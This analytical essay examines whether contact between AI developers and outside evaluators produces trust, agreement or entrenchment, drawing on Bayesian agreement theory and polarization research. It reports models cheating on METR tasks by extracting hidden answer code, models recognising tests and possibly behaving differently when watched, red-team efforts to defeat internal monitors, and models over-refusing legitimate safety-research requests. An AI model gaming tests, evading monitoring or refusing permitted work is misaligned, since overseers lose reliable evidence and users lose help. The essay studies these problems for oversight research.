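# Whether contact between AI developers and external evaluators builds trust or entrenches disagreement

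## What do AI developers and external evaluators do together, and what do they disagree about?

AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, now let external evaluators test those models, read their internal safety arguments and, in a few cases, work inside the company. These developers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. External evaluators are outside organisations that test a developer's models or review its safety claims. Only a few dozen exist worldwide, according to an estimate in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies how much models can do on their own and how far they could speed up AI research. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of the British government. Apollo Research looks for models that covertly work against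 their developers, and the nonprofit SecureBio tests what models can do in biology.

Contact here means any sustained exchange between AI developers and external evaluators. It might bring their judgements closer together, leave them disagreeing but more willing to rely on each other, or harden their original disagreement. Telling these outcomes apart requires being clear about what the two sides do together and what they dispute.

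### What each side wants

Developers have a credibility problem when they vouch for their own models, and outside evaluators can help with it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) list two benefits to the developer in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Outside testers find dangerous capabilities that the company's staff missed (and sometimes correct an overestimate), and governments, customers and the public have more confidence in the result. The developer weighs these benefits against the staff time, the possible delay to a release and the risk of leaks. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes companies worried that evaluators could pass proprietary information to rivals.

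Evaluators want enough access to support a conclusion, time to use it, and freedom to publish what they find. METR also has the longer-term aim of trying out how third-party evaluation could work, as it explains in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Evaluators and developers disagree over confidentiality, because developers often regard the facts that bear on a model's risk as trade secrets. But developers also benefit from evaluators' freedom to publish, since an endorsement is worth little if everyone knows the company could have suppressed an unfavorable one.

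Developers have more bargaining power than evaluators because no law in the United States or the European Union requires outside evaluation, so developers choose who gets access and on what terms. OpenAI and SecureBio agreed that SecureBio would have five business days to test a model called Astra before its release, but NPR reports that it got four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

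### Forms of contact, from shallow to deep

In the shallowest form of contact, the evaluator sends questions and tasks to a model through an interface and studies what comes back. Charnock and colleagues call this black-box access. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word, and may let the evaluator train the model further on chosen examples. With white-box access the evaluator can inspect and alter the internal computations themselves. The depth of model access is only one of the things that matter, since an evaluator also needs background information (what data the model trained on, what the company's own tests found) and time. The paper therefore combines model access and information into three levels:

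- AL1: black-box access and minimal information, which might suit a minor update to an existing model.
- AL2: grey-box access and substantial information, for releases with a significant jump in capability.
- AL3: white-box access and comprehensive information, for a step-change in capability or a release decision that depends on the evaluation.

Testing a model through an interface can leave many questions unanswered even when the developer gives fairly generous access. For its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had the final model, a version without safeguards, the model's raw reasoning text and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire. METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained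 the expected answer. As a result, the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR considered neither number robust. METR added that this kind of testing cannot establish whether a model is merely learning to evade its developer's monitoring, because finding out requires deep access to internal systems.

Reviewing a risk report goes further. A risk report is a developer's published argument about how much catastrophic risk its models pose. Anthropic's report of August 2026, described in *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, runs to 186 pages and covers misaligned behaviour, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. The reviewer examines the reasoning and the evidence behind it, some of which the public never sees. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*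 (2025), Anthropic supplied drafts with and without redactions (the removal of confidential passages before publication), so METR could judge whether the missing passages mattered to the argument.

Evaluators also want to interview staff, because documents contain only what somebody thought worth writing down. METR's proposed method for investigating incidents includes reading transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. However, an outsider often cannot prove what an employee said. Under its 2026 agreement with OpenAI, Apollo may publish information from such conversations only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

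Embedding is the closest form of contact. An embedded evaluator's staff work inside the developer, with access to internal systems and people, and can follow a model through training instead of first testing it shortly before release. Anthropic and OpenAI both signed agreements of broadly this kind in autumn 2026, on different terms.

Contact between AI developers and external evaluators is recent. In the first half of 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 before release. METR later asked people not to call that work auditing, because it had signed non-disclosure agreements, nobody formally expected the results to inform the release decision, and OpenAI had not given METR the final GPT-4 or the ability to train the model further. In 2024 the blog AI Lab Watch complained that METR seemed to have had no special access since then. The blog could find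 only one recent case of a developer sharing a model with an evaluator before release, a minimal arrangement between Google DeepMind and UK AISI. METR's *Featured Research* lists no model evaluation between March 2023 and August 2024, which is consistent with the complaint. Contact then increased quickly. METR assessed GPT-5 in August 2025 and published its first review of an Anthropic risk report that October. The 2026 entries in METR's *Updates* include more reviews, as well as three-week exercises in which METR staff tried to defeat the internal monitoring systems at Anthropic and, with a Redwood Research employee, at OpenAI. In August 2026 METR also published a brief investigation of a hacking incident that involved OpenAI's agents.

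### Testing for intentions

Many of the harder disputes concern alignment assessments, which test whether a model tends to act as its developer intends, rather than what it is able to do. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) explains how UK AISI builds one. The tested model plays a research assistant inside an AI company and gets a job such as preparing training data to make another model less inclined to preserve itself. A second model plays the human user and invents the output of the assistant's software tools. Every scenario contains opportunities to do the job badly on purpose. Automated graders then flag transcripts that look like sabotage, and people review them. The team found no sabotage in the four models it tested, and every flagged transcript that staff checked was a false alarm.

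Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, complicates a result like that. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test may behave differently in real use. Souly and colleagues measure evaluation awareness in two ways: how often a model mentions unprompted that it might be in a test, and how well it can tell tests from real use when asked. The two measures can move in opposite directions. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned evaluation in 2.3% of interactions, against about 11% for each of two earlier models, according to UK AISI results that Anthropic published in the model's system card (the report a developer issues with a release). But when UK AISI showed it pairs of conversations, it picked out the test 80% of the time, compared with 62% and 72% for the earlier models. A transcript with no mention of testing is therefore poor evidence that the model thought the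 situation was real.

### Three kinds of disagreement

Some disagreements are about what a model did, and these factual disputes are usually the easiest to settle, provided both sides can run the test. UK AISI told Anthropic that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused some requests to help with AI safety research. No Anthropic employee had reported refusals that got in the way of their work. Anthropic then wrote its own test requests, reproduced the refusals and tried to fix them. On those requests, the refusal rate fell from around 60% to 14% in Opus 4.6. UK AISI, using different tasks, measured a fall from about 60% to 26%. The figures differ, but both sides accept that the problem existed and shrank.

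Other disagreements are about evidential standards, meaning how much evidence, and what kind, a party requires before it accepts a claim. Apollo tested early versions of Opus 4.6 and found no egregious misalignment, but the model often remarked that it might be in a test. Apollo decided that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, and gave no formal assessment. UK AISI had three working days with an early version. It reported findings and listed evaluation awareness among their limitations, and Anthropic took the findings as largely corroborating its own analysis. The evaluators' responses may have differed partly because UK AISI's scenarios drew few remarks about testing. The parties differed over how strongly a transcript without misbehavior supports the claim that a model is aligned, and nobody contested what the transcripts contained.

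Disagreement about risk thresholds would remain even if the first two kinds disappeared. A risk threshold is the probability of harm above which a party would not go ahead. Suppose a developer and an evaluator both put the chance that a model contributes to a catastrophe at one in ten thousand. The developer might release it, reasoning that a less careful rival would otherwise take the lead. The evaluator might answer that a private company should not impose that risk on everyone else. More testing would not help resolve this disagreement unless it changed their estimates. Real examples are harder to identify, because a published estimate such as Anthropic's "very low but not negligible" for Opus 4.6 describes the size of the risk but not whether it is acceptable. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* comes close to an example. Its list of concerns calls the present state of AI development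 "chaotic and rushed" and includes doubts that security is good enough to stop adversaries from stealing dangerous models. Someone with these concerns could accept every test result for a particular model and still want its developer to slow down.

### Trust and agreement

Trust is a willingness to rely on another party's word or work without checking all of it. Agreement means that two parties judge some question the same way, and either trust or agreement can exist without the other.

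| | The two sides agree | The two sides disagree |
|---|---|---|
| **They trust each other** | The evaluator accepts the developer's conclusion and relies on some evidence it could not check. | The evaluator rejects the conclusion but believes the developer reported its data honestly, and the developer keeps sharing. |
| **They do not trust each other** | Both reach the same conclusion, each relying only on what it has verified for itself. | Each rejects the other's conclusion and suspects its data or its motives. |

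The dispute over refusals ended in agreement, but it is weak evidence of trust because Anthropic reproduced the finding before acting on it. Apollo's case suggests some trust. Apollo and Anthropic had not reached a shared verdict on Opus 4.6, yet Apollo co-wrote the paragraph explaining why its testing should not count for or against the model. Anthropic published the paragraph and said it remained interested in working with Apollo. This is what one would expect from parties that can disagree and keep working together, though one paragraph is thin evidence.

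Whether developers and evaluators trust each other is also a separate question from how much the public should trust them. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR relied on an informal understanding that they would look only for confidential material, and it reports that it changed no conclusions because of their review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

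Agreement alone is a poor measure of contact between developers and evaluators, because both can make the same error. The essay *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* points out that the models that judged Opus 4.8 came largely from its own model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Outside evaluators can have a similar problem. UK AISI used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to run its tests of Anthropic's models, and METR relied partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI when it judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other models. Agreement can also come from capture, in which an inspector comes to serve the interests or share the outlook of those it inspects, and outsiders may be unable to tell this from persuasion. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its risk assessments, but NPR quotes its disclosure that access to unreleased models and free computing "incentivize[s]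 a cordial relationship".

### What would count as evidence

Two sides converge on a question when their judgements move closer together, so showing convergence requires each side's answer to the same question before and after contact. Ideally, the record also shows who changed their view and which evidence or argument persuaded them. A developer that rewrites a paragraph after criticism may have changed only its wording, so a new experiment or a revised risk estimate is better evidence that it changed its mind. Changes to the models between reviews also confound the comparison. If an evaluator has fewer objections to this year's report than to last year's, the reason may be that the new model is easier to assess.

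Conduct is better evidence of trust than compliments are. A developer shows trust by sharing internal incidents it could have kept quiet, redacting less, or giving up the right to block a report's publication. An evaluator shows trust by relying on a developer's statement where it previously demanded proof. The strongest evidence is a developer inviting an evaluator back, on equal or better terms, after an unfavourable report. Wider access alone is ambiguous, because it can also result from political pressure or an evaluator's reputation for leniency.

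Entrenchment means that after contact each side holds its original position more firmly, or the two have moved further apart. A lasting disagreement is not enough, because an evaluator may repeat an objection for two years simply because the developer never produced the evidence that would answer it. Signs of entrenchment would include a party dismissing evidence that it had earlier said would change its mind, or raising its demands each time the other side met them. Withdrawing access or refusing to take part again would also be signs, if the dispute was the cause and not, say, a shortage of staff.

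## When should sharing evidence bring two parties to agree?

Two parties who start from the same assumptions, reason correctly and share everything they know should end up with the same estimate. Economists have proved stronger results, in which the parties agree without showing each other any evidence. But a developer and an evaluator only partly meet the conditions these results require, and some unmet conditions leave much more disagreement than others.

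### Pooling the evidence

In a hypothetical case, a developer and an evaluator both start out thinking there is a 5% chance that a new model is misaligned, meaning that it tends to act against its developer's intentions. This starting estimate is their prior. The developer then studies its private logs, and the evaluator studies a private file of incidents.

How far a piece of evidence should move an estimate depends on its likelihood ratio, the probability of seeing that evidence if the model is misaligned divided by the probability if it is aligned. The developer's clean logs are four times as likely if the model is aligned, so their ratio is 1/4. The evaluator's incidents are three times as likely if the model is misaligned, so their ratio is 3. To get its new estimate, called its posterior, each party turns its prior into odds (5% is odds of 1 to 19) and multiplies by the ratio.

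| | Likelihood ratio | Odds of misalignment | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both, at the start | none yet | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| Developer alone | 1/4 | 1 to 76 | 1.3% |
| Evaluator alone | 3 | 3 to 19 | 13.6% |
| Both, with evidence pooled | 3/4 | 3 to 76 | 3.8% |

Before they talk, the evaluator's estimate is about ten times the developer's, although neither has made a mistake. After they exchange files, both reach 3.8%, whereas averaging their separate estimates would give about 7.5%. Pooling evidence can also move both parties outside the range of their initial estimates. If each had held independent evidence with a ratio of 1/4, both would have estimated 1.3% before talking and 0.3% afterwards.

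Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the two bodies of evidence are independent, given the truth about the model. If the developer's logs already covered every incident in the evaluator's file, the developer would have taken those incidents into account, and the right shared estimate would be 1.3%.

### Agreement without showing the evidence

Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal, no matter how different the information behind them is. Common knowledge is a demanding condition because it requires that both people know the posteriors, that each knows the other knows them, that each knows the other knows that, and so on without end.

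To prove this, suppose it were common knowledge that the developer's estimate is 1.3%. Then every private finding that is consistent with the common knowledge would lead the developer to estimate 1.3%. The probability of misalignment given only the common knowledge is an average of those estimates, so it must also be 1.3%. If the evaluator's estimate of 13.6% were common knowledge too, the same reasoning would make that probability 13.6%. It cannot have both values, so the two estimates cannot both be common knowledge.

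Two people can know each other's estimates and still disagree. Aumann gives an example in which one person's estimate is 1/2 and the other's is 1/3. Each knows the other's estimate, but the disagreement can persist because the second person cannot be sure that the first knows the 1/3 estimate.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, showed how two people can reach common knowledge by taking turns announcing their estimates. Each treats the other's estimate as evidence of what the other has seen, and updates before announcing a new one. If they share a common prior and each side has a finite number of possible findings, they reach a shared estimate in a finite number of steps. In the invented case, the evaluator knows that the developer started at 5%, so the developer's announcement of 1.3% reveals that the logs carried a ratio of 1/4. The evaluator then moves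 to 3.8% and announces it. From this the developer can work out that the incident file had a ratio of 3, and it moves to 3.8% as well, without either side having shared a confidential file.

A forum review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* distinguishes this process from haggling. Each party has to ask what the other must have observed to hold its estimate, because moving towards the other's figure just to be agreeable teaches it nothing about the model.

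The process can also look like deadlock. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that, for any number of steps, two people can repeat the same conflicting estimates until the last step and then agree. They still learn from each repetition. If a developer hears an evaluator's concern and repeats its estimate, the evaluator learns that the developer's logs contained nothing that would have settled the matter. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) went further and proved that any finite sequence of announced estimates could be the start of a rational exchange, unless one person claims certainty and the other does not immediately agree. So a published record of two organisations restating opposed views does not by itself show that either is unreasonable. However, the proof works by inventing background information to fit the transcript, so it shows only that a rational explanation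 is possible, not that it is likely.

Two parties can agree on an estimate that is worse than the one they would have reached by sharing their evidence. In the forum review's example, Alice and Bob each roll a fair die in private and estimate the chance that the two numbers match. Whatever they roll, each estimates one in six, so exchanging estimates teaches them nothing. But if either revealed their roll, the other would know whether the numbers match. Similarly, a developer's access records and an evaluator's transcripts could each show no problem until someone compares their timestamps.

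Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that such cases are rare. If the dice are very slightly uneven, each estimate reveals the number it is based on. But then Alice and Bob have to report the difference between 16.8% and 17.0% and interpret it correctly. People who say "about one in six" would miss that difference, so real parties have good reason to share their observations as well as their conclusions.

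### Averaging opinions

People who cannot work out what another person's estimate is based on might move their own estimate part of the way towards it. The statistician Morris DeGroot modelled this in 1974. Each person in his model repeatedly replaces their estimate with a weighted average of their own and other people's, and the weights never change. Golub and Jackson (2007), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, studied when this process leads a group to the truth.

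Suppose the developer starts at 1% and the evaluator at 10%. In each round, the developer puts a weight of 0.1 on the evaluator's view and 0.9 on its own, while the evaluator puts 0.3 on the developer's view and 0.7 on its own. After one round the developer is at 1.9% and the evaluator at 7.3%. After two, they are at 2.44% and 5.68%. Each round shrinks the gap by 40%, and both converge on 3.25%.

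The final figure is a weighted average of the two starting estimates. The developer's share is the weight the evaluator gives the developer divided by the sum of the weights the two parties give each other, which is 0.3/(0.1 + 0.3), or three quarters. The evaluator's share is the remaining quarter. If the weights were swapped, so that the developer deferred more, the same starting estimates would lead to a consensus of 7.75%. The consensus changes even though the model under test is the same, because it depends on who defers to whom and not on who is right.

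Agreeing faster does not make the parties more accurate. If both cross-weights doubled, to 0.2 and 0.6, only a fifth of the gap would remain after each round, but the parties would still end at 3.25%. Golub and Jackson likewise found that how quickly a group reaches consensus is unrelated to whether the consensus is accurate. A large group whose members begin with independent and unbiased estimates will reach an accurate consensus if no member keeps a substantial share of the influence as the group grows. One developer and one evaluator cannot meet this condition, because one of them always has at least half the influence.

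The model is only a rough guide, because real people can adjust how much they trust each other. But it describes how contact could produce agreement without either side learning anything about the AI system.

### When both sides have seen everything

Sometimes two parties have the same evidence and still disagree. Philosophers have debated what they should do if they are epistemic peers, people who are equally well informed and about equally good at judging the question. Some take a conciliatory view, that each should move towards the other's position, while others take a steadfast view, that it can be reasonable to keep one's own.

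Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends a strong conciliatory position, the equal weight view. In his example, you and a friend judge a long series of horse races without learning the results, and you consider her as good a judge as you are. If you were entitled to be 70% confident of being right each time you disagreed, then after many disagreements you could conclude that you were much the better judge, even though you had checked your verdicts only against themselves. Elga finds this absurd and concludes that you should have thought each of you equally likely to be right. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of disagreement*, is also sympathetic to splitting the difference.

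On the equal weight view, your confidence after a disagreement should depend on how likely you would have thought yourself to be right, before working through the disputed issue, given the circumstances in which the disagreement arose. This means you don't have to take every answer seriously. In a case Elga borrows from Christensen, two friends calculate their share of a modest restaurant bill, and one gets $28 while the other gets $280. The friend who got $28 can reasonably stay confident, because before doing the sum they would have agreed that if one answer looked absurd, whoever gave it had probably made the mistake.

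Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that equal weight makes the original evidence irrelevant. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.2 for a claim. One peer reads it correctly and says 0.2, while the other misreads it and says 0.8. On the equal weight view, both should move to 0.5. Kelly accepts that the first peer might need to move a little, but finds it implausible that both should move equally far. He also describes two peers who misread evidence that supports 0.3. One says 0.7 and the other 0.9, so they split the difference and agree on 0.8. On the equal weight view, their confidence is now reasonable, even though the evidence supports only 0.3. Kelly instead defends the total evidence view, on which people should believe what all their evidence supports, including both the original evidence and the fact that a peer disagrees.

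The difficulty for Kelly's view is that the peer who misread the evidence usually feels just as sure as the one who read it correctly. Elga would say that comparing verdicts gives neither of them any reason to think they are the careful one. I think the two views differ less in practice than in theory, because under either one the parties gain from going back to the evidence. Anthropic did this when it reproduced the refusals that UK AISI had reported, so nobody had to decide whose word deserved more weight.

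Elga also limits the scope of the equal weight view. Disputes on controversial subjects tend to come in clusters, and someone who differs from us on many connected matters may not count as a peer on any of them. An evaluator might think that a developer is wrong about how readily training produces hidden aims, how well monitoring catches them and how much a clean test result proves. The evaluator would rely on those related judgements when deciding who is more likely to be right about a particular model, and would favour itself. The developer could do the same. Neither would then have to change its view very much, even on a conciliatory view of disagreement. This makes Elga's position easier to accept, but it also means that the advice to conciliate is weakest where two organisations disagree most broadly.

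### How well developers and evaluators meet the conditions

Two sides with unequal access can still agree, since Aumann's theorem allows them to have completely different information. Agreement becomes harder when neither knows how much evidence the other has. Aumann illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. If one person tosses it once and sees heads, and the other tosses it once and sees tails, their estimates that the next toss will be heads are 2/3 and 1/3. Their estimates would be the same if each had tossed it four times, with one seeing three heads and the other three tails. Someone who hears only "1/3" cannot tell whether it is based on one toss or four, and might be inclined to favour their own observations. Aumann's result implies that ideal reasoners would still reach agreement through further rounds of announcements, but a developer and an evaluator may get only one round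 before a release.

A developer might also dismiss an evaluator's estimate because the evaluator has not seen the internal logs. In a similar case from Elga, a weather forecaster puts the chance of rain at 5% without knowing that you have been seeding the clouds. If you trust her judgement, you should believe what she would believe if she knew about the seeding, rather than adopting her 5% or ignoring her. Likewise, a developer that respects an evaluator's judgement should ask what the evaluator would conclude from the logs, and the simplest way to find out is to show the evaluator the logs.

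Confidentiality would matter less if the parties exchanged precise estimates, because each could use the other's number without seeing the documents behind it. Developers often publish phrases instead, such as Anthropic's "very low but not negligible". In the invented case, if the developer says only that its estimate is below 2%, the evaluator can work out that the pooled figure is below about 5.8%, but not whether it is 5% or 0.5%. The evaluator also needs to know whether the confidential logs overlap with its own file, which it cannot learn from an estimate alone.

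Different priors are harder to overcome. Suppose the developer's prior is 1% and the evaluator's is 20%, and they share all their evidence and agree that its combined likelihood ratio is 3/4. The developer ends at about 0.75% and the evaluator at about 15.8%, with nothing left to disclose. If neither knows the other's prior, announcing estimates also works badly, because a figure of 1.3% could come from a 5% prior and clean logs or from a 1.3% prior and uninformative logs. A developer could remove this ambiguity by stating its prior and its reading of the evidence separately.

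Scholars dispute whether reasonable people can have different priors. Aumann cites the economist John Harsanyi's argument that people should assign different probabilities only when they have different information. If Harsanyi is right, the developer's 1% and the evaluator's 20% reflect earlier experience that they could, in principle, also share. Aumann noticed that people who respect each other's opinions still "disagree heartily" about probabilities. He thought this might count against Harsanyi, though not conclusively, since each person may suspect the other of systematic bias. Kelly doubts that a body of evidence always supports exactly one level of confidence. If it doesn't, there is some room for lasting disagreement between reasonable people.

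Strong enough evidence would make the difference in priors unimportant. With a combined likelihood ratio of 1/1000, the same two parties would end at about 0.001% and 0.025%. Alignment assessments may struggle to provide evidence that strong because of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Suppose an aligned model always passes a test, while a misaligned one recognises the test and passes 80% of the time. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 and lowers a 5% estimate of the probability of misalignment only to about 4%. Repeating the test adds little if the model recognises it in the same way each time. The two sides may also disagree about the likelihood ratio, in which case the same result can move their estimates further apart.

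Incentives to persuade make an exchange of evidence less trustworthy. Aumann explains how posteriors could become common knowledge by supposing that two people tell each other their estimates "and trust each other". But a developer has commercial reasons to report a low risk, and an evaluator may want to look rigorous or keep its access. Even a developer that reports honestly on the logs it shares can choose which logs to share.

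In the invented case, suspicion makes the evaluator update less on the developer's report. Suppose clean logs appear 20% of the time when a model is misaligned and 80% of the time when it is not, which gives the ratio of 1/4. If the evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that the developer would report clean logs whatever they contained, the report's likelihood ratio is (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5)/(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5), or 2/3. The evaluator's estimate of the chance of misalignment falls from 13.6% to only 9.5%, while a developer that fully trusts the evaluator moves to 3.8%. If spot checks raised the evaluator's confidence in the developer's honesty to 90%, the same report would lower the evaluator's estimate to about 5.1%.

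## How can the same evidence push two careful parties further apart?

Sharing evidence brings two parties' estimates closer only if they agree on what the evidence means. If they don't, the same test result can make a developer more confident that its model is safe and an evaluator less confident. Psychologists studied this kind of divergence for decades before anyone tested AI models, and many took it as proof that people reason badly.

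### The capital punishment experiments

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, recruited 48 students, half of whom supported the death penalty and half of whom opposed it. Each student read about two invented studies, one concluding that capital punishment deters murder and the other that it does not. For each study, students saw the result first, then read about the method and what critics had said about it. After each step, they rated how much their view had changed, on a scale from −8 to +8. By the end, supporters reported moving 1.5 points further in favour, and opponents 1.7 points further against.

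The two groups moved apart only after they read the details. After seeing only a card stating a study's result, both groups reported moving towards that result, on average. Then they read the methods, and each group concentrated on the flaws in the study it disagreed with.

Asking people how far their views have moved is unreliable, because someone who has just criticised a study may report a firmer view without holding one. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) also observed polarisation on capital punishment, but again in self-reported changes. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, distinguished people who moved from a moderate view to an extreme one from those who started neutral and formed an opinion. They found that mixed evidence sometimes makes moderate people more extreme, but not often.

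Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, tested for backlash, meaning a change of view in the opposite direction to the evidence. They randomly assigned people to different evidence and compared the groups' views afterwards, so nobody had to judge their own change of mind. In the first experiment, 2,122 Americans answered questions about gun control shortly after the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando. Evidence against gun laws reduced support for stricter laws by 7 or 8 percentage points among people who had favoured them. In the second, 1,169 people watched videos about the minimum wage. Two videos in favour of an increase raised opponents' preferred wage by about 60 cents an hour and supporters' by about $1.40.

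For the third experiment, they adapted the 1979 materials and gave 686 people pairs of studies on capital punishment. A later *Errata* corrected the participant numbers for the second and third experiments but changed no conclusions. People who read two studies supporting deterrence believed in it more, by about one point on a seven-point scale, than people who read two studies against it. The difference was nearly the same for supporters and opponents of the death penalty. Across all three experiments, 23 of 24 estimated effects were in the direction of the evidence.

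The third experiment also gives a reason to distrust the original finding. In one condition, 118 people read one study on each side, as the students had in 1979. When asked how far their views had moved, supporters and opponents again reported shifts in opposite directions, of about 2.6 and 3.1 points. The 1979 result therefore replicates when people report their own change, but comparing randomly assigned groups shows no backlash.

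Guess and Coppock point out that averages can hide a minority who reacted against the evidence. They also speculate that backlash might be more common where opponents routinely insult each other. Developers and evaluators are mostly polite, so a more important limitation for them is that when supporters and opponents both move one point in the same direction, the distance between them stays the same. The experiments therefore give good reason to doubt that contrary evidence usually backfires, but they don't show that it brings people together.

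### When opposite reactions are reasonable

Two people can move in opposite directions on the same evidence without either making a mistake. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, describe two spectators who glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Both see that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white and concludes that Smith is the better player. Bob thinks Jones is playing white and concludes the opposite. They agree about the board and about what good chess looks like, and disagree only about who is playing which color.

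If the evidence depends only on whether the hypothesis is true, and two people agree on how probable it is in each case, they have the same likelihood ratio and must shift their beliefs in the same direction. They can shift in opposite directions when the evidence also depends on something else about which they hold different beliefs. For example, a high cholesterol reading might point to one disease in a patient with low blood sugar and to another in a patient with high blood sugar. Two doctors with different guesses about the patient's blood sugar could then each become surer of their original diagnosis.

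Jern and colleagues use this to reinterpret the capital punishment experiment. Alice is 80% confident that the death penalty deters crime, but thinks there is only a 20% chance that most experts agree with her. Bob's probabilities are the reverse. Both assume that studies usually find the truth when the experts are right, and are no better than a coin toss when the experts are wrong, because researchers' biases get in the way. Each then has a reason to dismiss the study that contradicts their view as a product of expert bias. With the probabilities in the paper, one study on each side takes Alice from 80% to about 88% and Bob from 20% to about 12%.

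Nobody knows whether the students in 1979 made assumptions like these, and Jern and colleagues don't claim they did. To test whether people can reason this way, they asked 417 people to diagnose a patient who had one of four invented diseases, which fell into two classes. Everyone saw a chart of how common each disease was, and then two contradictory test results. In one condition, one test pointed to the most common disease and the other to the rarest, so a careful reasoner would dismiss the latter and become more confident. When the researchers reminded people that the tests couldn't both be right, 43% did become more confident, compared with 22% in a control condition where the tests identified only the class. Without the reminder, the most common response was to become less confident, which was a mistake. The researchers call these results "qualified support", since people partly followed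 the logic but many did something else.

### One test result, two readings

An alignment assessment can produce the same kind of split. Suppose a developer and an evaluator both start out thinking there is a 5% chance that a new model is misaligned. Both expect an aligned model to pass a test 90% of the time, failing when it does something clumsy that looks like sabotage. The developer thinks a misaligned model would pass only 20% of the time. The evaluator is worried about evaluation awareness, as METR has been in its reviews of Anthropic's reports, and thinks a misaligned model would recognise the test and pass 98% of the time.

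The model passes. For the developer, the likelihood ratio is 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, so the odds of misalignment fall from 1:19 to about 1:86. For the evaluator, the ratio is 0.98/0.9, or about 1.09, so the odds rise slightly.

| Assumed pass rate of a misaligned model | Before the test | After a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (developer) | 5% | 1.2% | 29.6% |
| 98% (evaluator) | 5% | 5.4% | 1.0% |
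| 60% (if both accepted this figure) | 5% | 3.4% | 17.4% |

The evaluator's seemingly odd reaction to a failure follows from the same assumption. If a misaligned model would take care to pass, a model that fails is probably not hiding anything. A real evaluator would look at what the model did wrong before concluding this, and some failures would alarm evaluators whatever they assumed.

Aumann's theorem does not rule out this disagreement, because the common prior would have to cover how the test behaves, and these two parties share only their prior about misalignment. The chess spectators are in the same position. Both parties could even agree that a misaligned model passes every test it recognises and 15% of the others. The developer's 20% would then mean the developer thinks the model has about a 6% chance of recognising the test, and the evaluator's 98% would mean the evaluator thinks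 that chance is about 98%.

More tests of the same kind would widen the disagreement. If a model either always or never recognises this kind of test, five passes in a row would move the developer's estimate to about 0.5% and the evaluator's to about 8%. If the developer answered the evaluator's doubts with a longer list of passed tests, the evaluator would have reason to treat that list as evidence for the opposite conclusion.

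A better response is to measure the pass rate of misaligned models directly. The two parties could train some models to pursue a hidden aim, put them through the test and count how many runs they pass. If the models passed 60 of 100 runs and both parties accepted that rate, both would put the chance that the new model is misaligned at about 3.4%. Their estimates would still be close if each party gave its original guess the weight of ten runs. The developer would then estimate the pass rate at (2 + 60)/110, or 56%, and the evaluator at (9.8 + 60)/110, or 63%. Given that the new model passed, their estimates of the chance of misalignment would be 3.2% and 3.6%, compared with 1.2% and 5.4% before the measurement.

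The evaluator might object that a model trained to misbehave is an imperfect stand-in for one that became misaligned by accident, which might be better at spotting tests. If the evaluator thought there was only an even chance that the measurement carried over, it would end at 4.5% instead of 3.6%. The objection is reasonable, but the evaluator should raise it before anyone runs the experiment, and say what kind of deliberately misaligned model it would accept. Otherwise the developer can't tell whether the evaluator really doubts the method or would have found fault with any result.

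UK AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 could usually identify a test, which bears on the quantity the two parties disagree about. The finding doesn't settle their disagreement, because a model that can identify a test when asked may not consider, while it works, whether it's being tested.

### Discounting evidence from the other side

In that example, each party believed the other's data. Parties can also drift apart when they trust data less because it comes from someone whose views seem wrong. In *Scientific Polarization*, O'Connor and Weatherall (2017) built a computer model of a scientific community in which this distrust is the only cause of division. The agents all want the truth and report their results honestly.

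The agents choose between two options, which could be two treatments for a disease. Option A works half the time, and everyone knows this. Option B is either slightly better or slightly worse. It is in fact better, but the agents have to find that out. Each simulation then runs as follows:

1. Every agent starts with a random credence, a number between 0 and 1 that represents how confident it is that B is better.
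2. Agents with a credence below 0.5 use A. This produces no new information, because they already know how well A works. The other agents try B a fixed number of times and count the successes.
3. All agents see all the results.
4. Each agent updates its credence, giving less weight to results from agents whose credences are far from its own. The next round then begins.

If the agents skip the discounting in step 4, they always reach a consensus. They usually settle on B, though early bad luck sometimes makes everyone give up on it.

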